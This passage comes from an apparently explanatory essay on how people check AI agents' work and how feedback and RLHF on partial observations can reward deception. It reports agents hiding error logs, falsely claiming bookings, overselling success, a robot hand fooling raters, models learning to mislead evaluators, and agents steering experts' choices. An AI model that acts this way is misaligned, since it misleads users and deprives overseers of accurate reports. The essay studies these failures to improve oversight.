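The slowdown result is out of date because it concerns tools from early 2025. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warns against presenting the 18% as a finding, since METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable. Many developers would no longer work without AI, so the experiment lost some of the people and tasks that AI may help most. METR thinks developers are probably faster with AI now, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the benefit has grown (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study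 that said devs were actually slower*). The follow-up therefore can't show whether developers have become better at judging their own speed.

An experiment with negotiating agents had a similar result. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a marketplace in which agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. In some runs, people were randomly assigned an agent that used either a strong model or a weaker one. The strong model sold a broken folding bike for $65, and the weaker one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. They could check what their agent had sold and for how much, but not what a better agent would have got.

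It can also be hard to tell how much of the work was the agent's. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. For each of four choices of method, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, analysts who had already stated a different preference switched in 60% of cases. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where they came from.

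Both options were reasonable here, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. Just over half of the analysts felt the final recommendation was more their own judgement than the agent's, and they may have been right, since the agent influenced the recommendation less than it influenced the choices of method. But an analyst who forgets that the agent suggested a method won't learn anything about the agent if the method turns out badly.

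### When the agent says it isn't sure

An agent can help users decide when to check its answers by saying when it is unsure. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) tested phrases such as "I'm not sure…" in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that these phrases prompt people to verify an answer, and report positive effects on user experience. This is encouraging because a company might otherwise avoid such phrases for fear of annoying its customers.

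People who checked using the agent's explanation reported trusting and relying on the agent less than those who went to the sources of the information. But they found the experience smoother, probably because they didn't have to go elsewhere. If people chose their own way of checking, some of the difference in trust may have existed before they checked. Expertise reduced overreliance and made checking more efficient.

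Lower trust is an improvement only if people had been trusting the agent too much. Cues of doubt also have to appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 40. If it expresses doubt at random, those 40 will contain about 12 of the errors. If the doubt is well placed, they might contain 20, and someone who checked only those answers could catch two thirds of the errors. The other 60 answers would still include 10 errors, so the absence of a cue doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

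Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. The study didn't measure whether Claude Code asked more often when it was about to make a mistake.

### Trust, confidence and prediction

Trust, confidence and accurate prediction are different, though studies of people and AI often treat them as much the same thing. Trust is a general willingness to rely on the agent. Confidence is how sure someone is that a particular answer is right. Prediction is judging how likely the agent is to succeed at a task it hasn't done yet, and only this judgment directly helps a user decide what to delegate. Someone might trust an agent in general, doubt one of its answers, and have no idea whether it could do a new task.

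Confidence can rise even as accuracy falls. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. When they saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI, their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. People using the tools for reviewing finished work showed a similar mismatch, so confidence is a poor measure of what people know about an agent.

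The Marvin experiments come closer to measuring prediction because players had to judge when the AI would be wrong, but Marvin only labelled simple objects. People in *Plan-Then-Execute* judged an agent's plans correctly about half the time, but the study didn't test whether checking many runs would make them better at predicting.

An experiment could test this directly. Experts would first grade 30 finished runs by one agent on shopping, spreadsheet and research tasks. Four groups of participants would then review those runs. One group would see only the agent's closing message. Another would check the runs with the usual trace, and a third would use a better tool, such as one that reopens the pages behind each answer. The fourth would learn the experts' verdict after each run. Everyone would then estimate the agent's chance of success on 20 new tasks before seeing any results.

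The researchers could grade each estimate by its Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent succeeds on 95% of spreadsheet tasks and 45% of research tasks, with equal numbers of each.

| What the participant predicts | Average score |
|---|---|
| 85% for every task | 0.23 |
| 70% for every task, the true average | 0.21 |
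| 95% for spreadsheets and 45% for research | 0.15 |

Correcting users' estimates of the agent's average success rate improves their predictions a little, but learning which tasks it fails at improves them much more. If checking with the better tool gave participants an accurate picture of what the agent can do, they should predict almost as well as those who had learnt the experts' verdicts. The researchers would ask about trust and confidence separately, to see whether either correlates with better predictions. They could then update the agent and measure how many more runs each group needed to predict accurately again.

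## How checking shapes the feedback an agent receives

People can't give an agent useful feedback on work they can't check, as Bansal and colleagues warned. They can respond only to what they noticed, whether they correct the agent, rate its work or simply accept it. A correction changes what the agent does for one user, while a rating or an acceptance can become training data for a model that many people will use.

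### Naming the step that went wrong

Suppose an agent takes eight steps to work out what a family would save with aquarium passes, and makes up the youth price in the fifth. If the user says only "the answer is wrong", the agent doesn't learn which step to fix. It might redo the arithmetic, switch to weekend prices or change its assumption about where the family lives, and the user would have to check a new total each time. If every step were equally likely to be wrong and the agent tried them one at a time, it would need four or five attempts on average to reach the faulty one. If the user instead says "You estimated the youth price, so find the real one", the agent can go straight to that step. A capable agent might find the fault sooner by rereading its own log, but if it accepted the estimate the first time, it may accept it again.

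An objection that gives no reasons can also make an agent abandon correct work. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with people even when those people are mistaken. It suggests that training on human ratings has taught models to treat a request to reconsider as a sign that the first answer was wrong. The researchers couldn't examine the models' internals, so this is only an explanation that fits their data. If it is right, a user who asks "are you sure?" and gets a different answer can't tell which answer to believe.

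The paper proposes separating factual corrections from preferences when people challenge an agent. A hotel-booking agent should simply follow a preference such as "I'd rather pay less", but it should check a factual claim such as "That price leaves out tax" before accepting it.

Naming a step helps only if it is the right step. A user who blames the arithmetic for an invented price could lead a deferential agent to change correct sums. It is safer to include the evidence, such as "the youth price isn't on the page you cited", so that the agent can check it. Finding that evidence takes more work than saying that a total looks too high, because the user has to open the trace or use a tool like PISTA that shows the formula behind each step.

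Specific criticism doesn't fully make up for an incomplete request. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user starts with incomplete instructions, inspects the agent's files and gives specific criticism until it has conveyed the whole task. The agents often recovered most of what the user wanted and wrote cleaner code as they revised, but the strongest models solved only about half as many tasks as they did without this back-and-forth. The benchmark doesn't compare specific criticism with vague complaints, so it can't show how much naming the faulty step helps.

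### What developers push back on

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection of real coding sessions that several of the studies above used. By September 2026, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories. In the sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back on the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

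The researchers distinguish three kinds of pushback, apart from interruptions:

- **Corrections** supply missing information or redirect the agent. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used.
- **Rejections** undo or refuse the work. One user reverted changes that the agent had already committed and asked for a completely different approach.
- **Failure reports** say that something doesn't work. After one agent reported a successful fix, the user sent a screenshot of the feature still broken.

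These figures don't show that agents make a mistake in half of all turns, because the definition of a correction includes changes of mind, such as deciding to skip the tests after all. The labelling was also done by a small AI model, whose labels for whether a message was pushback matched human labels on only 79 of 100 test messages. The figures imply nearly six pushbacks per session, while Tang and colleagues found less than one objection per session in a partly overlapping collection, so the two studies must be counting quite different things.

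*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses another definition of pushback, which includes questions that doubt the agent's choice but excludes messages that add information the agent couldn't have had. SWE-chat classifies "why did you use a list here?" as an ordinary question and supplying missing context as a correction.

The topics that attract pushback are more informative than the overall rate. User interface work and debugging of the records that accompany code changes had the highest rate, at 74% each. The debugging came mostly from a single repository. A misplaced button is obvious as soon as the page loads, so interface work could draw more objections even if agents made no more mistakes there. Baumann and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and users may instead be pickier about how things look.

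Security flaws are much harder to see. When the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the programmer and the agent both contributed. A third of the scanner's findings came from one rule, so the count doesn't measure how dangerous the code was. But users pushed back at about the same rate in both kinds of session, so they evidently weren't objecting in proportion to the flaws.

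Users are especially likely to interrupt when an agent presents a finished plan, a point where corrections take little work. Plan presentations made up about 0.1% of the agents' tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

### What silence can mean

A user who says nothing may be happy with the agent's work. They may also have skipped checking it, missed an error, fixed an error themselves, or given up on the agent.

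Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and gets 30 wrong. The user notices 15 of the errors, tells the agent about 10, and fixes the other 5 without mentioning them. The agent receives no objection to the remaining 90 tasks, even though 20 of them are wrong. If it treats silence as approval, it will misjudge more than a fifth of those 90 tasks.

People often seem to fix an agent's work without telling the agent. In SWE-chat, programmers deleted about 30% of the lines agents had written before they committed the code. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 of these deletions, and in 92 the deleted code didn't reappear in the commit in any form. Unless the programmer explained the deletion, the agent had no way to learn what was wrong with the code.

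If a user gives up and discards everything the agent did, the session never enters the collection. An AI model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If discarded sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the overall average would be 58.6.

Acceptance is also ambiguous as feedback. Programmers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote almost all the code, and 55.9% when they and the agent shared the work. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's work may have been better in the first case, or the programmers may have examined it less.

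Fewer corrections can mean better work if the checking stays the same. In *SWE-Together* (2026), where simulated users worked with coding agents on tasks from real sessions, the more capable agents needed fewer corrections. The benchmark separately measured whether the final code was correct. Outside a benchmark, an agent may get fewer corrections because its user has come to trust it and stopped looking.

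### A robot hand in front of the camera

The second way an agent receives feedback is through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's behaviour, and training then makes the behaviour they approve of more likely. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, developed with DeepMind. A simulated agent starts by moving at random. A person watches pairs of short clips of its behaviour and picks the clip in each pair that is closer to the goal. Software uses these choices to build a reward model, which predicts what the person would prefer. The agent then practises to score well on that model.

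A person taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by making about 900 choices, which took less than an hour. The accompanying paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), estimates that 5,000 judgements take about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The method is attractive because a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

The weakness appeared in the same project when a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learnt instead to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters approved this behaviour, so training reinforced it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the raters judge depth.

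Someone who rates an agent today is in a similar position, relying on the trace and the closing message instead of the camera. Lang, Foote and colleagues note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) that ChatGPT users could give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages behind it, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such feedback. Measuring quality by the share of an agent's lines that programmers keep would have the same weakness. SWE-chat sessions in which agents wrote nearly everything would score higher than those in which programmers and agents shared the work, although their code had about three times as many security findings per line.

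### When raters see only part of a run

Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically what training on partial information favours. In their model:

- A run is a sequence of states, *s*, and G(*s*) is how good it really was by the rater's own standards.
- The rater sees only some of it, such as a log on a screen, and forms a belief about which runs could have produced what they saw.
- G_obs(*s*) is the value the rater expects the run to have under that belief.

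When the rater compares two runs, the chance that they prefer *s* to *s′* is:

P(*s* preferred) = σ(β[G_obs(*s*) − G_obs(*s′*)])

The function σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how reliably the rater picks the run that looks better to them. Ordinary RLHF assumes that raters saw everything, so it treats G_obs as G. With unlimited comparisons, it would produce an agent that maximises J_obs (its average G_obs over many runs) rather than J (its average true value).

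A rater can overestimate a run by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) or underestimate it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). It follows that:

J_obs = J + average E⁺ − average E⁻

Training can therefore make an agent look better by improving its work, by making raters overestimate it more, or by making them underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the agent that would truly be best:

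- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the agent more, and J_obs is higher.
- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the agent less, but J is lower. The agent has spent effort on looking good at the expense of the work.

They prove that if training produces an agent that looks best but isn't, the agent must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that a given run always looks the same to the rater, and that the truly best agent doesn't look equally good. By the formula, J_obs can rise while J falls only if the overestimates grow or the underestimates shrink.

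In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. The agent can hide any error messages by adding a few characters to the command. If the installation fails with the errors hidden, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points to the user, skipping it 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −8. The installation works half the time. A user who sees no mention of CUDA thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, so they expect the run to be worth −2.

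| What the agent does | Average true value | Average value as it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Skips CUDA | 0 | −2.0 |

Training would favour hiding the errors, although the user would be better off seeing them. This would change only if the user suspected a hidden failure more than 62.5% of the time.

Too much suspicion causes the other failure. In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a package for numerical work, and the log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. Suppose success is worth 10 points. A user who sees nothing thinks there is an even chance that the agent skipped the job, so the run looks worth 5. If the agent prints a long log instead, the user is sure that it did the work but loses 2 points' worth of patience, so the run both looks and is worth 8. Training would favour the long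 log, although the user would be better off with the short one and a bit more trust.

The theorem describes the result of training on unlimited data, so it doesn't show how often real models end up like this. Lang and colleagues confirmed their predictions mainly in these small examples, with a simulated rater.

### How many false claims raters have to catch

The incentive to make false claims is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an agent can't book a flight because the reservation system is down. If it says so, the user approves 20% of the time, since they still have no flight. If it claims to have booked the flight, the user approves unless they catch the lie. When users catch a share *c* of false claims, training favours the false claim if:

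1 − c > 0.2

So the feedback favours lying until users catch more than 80% of false claims. If they catch half, the false claim wins approval 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the honest report. If better checking caught 75%, the false claim would still win approval slightly more often, at 25%.

People reviewing agents' work often miss errors. Even with the best of the Magentic-UI displays, participants caught only 65% of wrong answers. Those answers were wrong for many reasons, so the rate at which people catch deliberate false claims could differ.

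Catching more than 80% of false claims on average may not be enough either. Suppose users catch 98% of false claims about flights but only 66% of false claims about having run tests. If the two are equally common, users catch 82% overall. Training would discourage false claims about flights but still favour those about tests, which users approve 34% of the time, so the false claims that remained would be the ones users are worst at catching.

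Deployed agents sometimes claim work they haven't done, though this incentive may not be the reason. They don't appear to do so constantly. An analysis by the Transluce Docent Team, cited by Baumann and colleagues, found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on imperfect judgements makes errors harder to catch (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' outputs before and after training.

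In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage.

In the second task, a model wrote short programs. A pilot study had shown that people usually tested a program on two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

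| Task | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | Wrong work that evaluators accepted | Rise in approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewards from similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Questions, rewards from chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazier.

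The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. This pushed evaluators towards running tests instead of reading the code, and the model had learnt to pass simple tests. One program passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set but typically failed the evaluators' first test.

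If this happens in practice, the catch rate in the flight example will fall as the model trains. By these figures, evaluators caught about 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% after it. Raters who catch enough errors at the start may therefore miss too many once a model has trained on their approval.

But these results are in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the three experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

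One failed replication doesn't show whether the results of the other two experiments hold, but it is a good reason not to rely on the size of the effects. Bugs aside, the programming experiment rewarded passing two easy tests, so it shows what can happen when the check used in training is very weak. A developer with better tests might not see the same result.

### Giving raters more to go on

One remedy is to let raters see more, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Another is to train models on whether the work is correct. When Wen and colleagues did this, the models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. But a developer can do this only where it knows the right answer, and having experts judge without a time limit is too expensive for large-scale training.

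Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few full reviews, in which the rater sees everything, with many quick ones. In the flight example, suppose full reviews catch every false claim and quick ones catch half. Fully reviewing 10% of runs would raise the catch rate only from 50% to 55%. Catching more than 80% would require fully reviewing more than 60% of runs.

A penalty for caught lies could deter more lying with fewer resources. If an approval scores 1 and a caught lie scores −1 instead of 0, lying scores lower on average than telling the truth once raters catch more than 40% of false claims, so a 55% catch rate would be enough. But raters make mistakes, so a heavy penalty would also punish some agents that had told the truth. It would do little to deter false claims that raters almost never catch.

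Developers could also account for what raters couldn't see. In four simulated tests, Lang and colleagues' adjusted version of RLHF found the best behaviour three times, while the ordinary version never did. They attribute one of these successes to luck. The method requires the developer to know what raters believe when they see a given log, though the researchers prove that small errors in this knowledge do little harm in some cases. And if two outcomes always look the same to raters, the developer can't learn from their choices which one they would prefer.

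### Rewarding an agent for admitting failure

Raters could also approve of honest reports more often. If they approved 60% of honest admissions of failure instead of 20%, they would only have to catch just over 40% of lies for honesty to win approval more often than lying.

The drawback is that approving admissions of failure weakens the agent's incentive to keep trying. Suppose the agent could find another way to book the flight 30% of the time if it kept trying, and always reports the result honestly. If raters approve 20% of admissions, trying raises its approval rate from 20% to 44%. If they approve 60%, trying raises it only from 60% to 72%, and if they approve every admission, trying doesn't raise it at all. Training could then produce an agent that gives up early and admits it.

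It would be better to reward the admission only when the agent couldn't have done the task. Developers can do this in training by setting tasks they know are impossible, much as OpenAI tests its models with a broken search tool. In ordinary use, the rater would have to find out whether the agent could have succeeded, which may be harder than checking the work.

### Waiting for the result

Users could rate the work later, when they know how it turned out. A traveller who rates a booking agent right after it reports success may believe they have a flight when they don't. If they rate it after the airline's confirmation should have arrived, they will catch nearly every false booking without inspecting anything.

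Waiting for results before rating an agent's work is less effective when errors stay hidden. A security flaw may not come to light for years, and a shopper may never discover that a cheaper apartment was available. Results also depend on things outside the agent's control. A sound investment can lose money, and a badly tested program can run without trouble for months. If a developer waits six months for ratings, by then it may have replaced the model that did the work.

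*RLHS* (2025) proposes using simulated hindsight in training, which would avoid waiting for real outcomes. The feedback could be no better than the simulation. If the simulation included a booking only because the agent said it had made one, a false claim would still win approval.

### Training for work that is easier to check

The remaining approach is to change the work itself. A developer could reward a program for being correct and for letting someone with limited time see that it is. For the aquarium task, the agent could earn the reward only if it gave the page where it found each price. It would then lose the reward for an invented price even if the rater never suspected anything.

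The tangled programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment suggest why this might help, if that finding holds up. When tests miss an error, people may still find it by reading the code, provided the code is readable. The researchers did not reward the model for readability, so writing programs that were harder to follow did not reduce its reward.

However, readable code can still be wrong, and a page can exist without being the right one. If the reward depends on how clear people find the work, the agent may learn to write tidy function names and confident explanations without fixing its mistakes. It would be better to measure whether people given a few minutes accept the correct programs and reject the faulty ones. The developer would have to include faulty programs on purpose and know where the faults were.

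Rewarding agents for evidence can also lead them to provide too much, such as 40 screenshots for a calculation that needs two. The developer could limit this by reducing the reward as the rater spends more time checking. It would still be hard to show that a search was complete, so rewarding checkable work may favour narrow searches that are easy to document.
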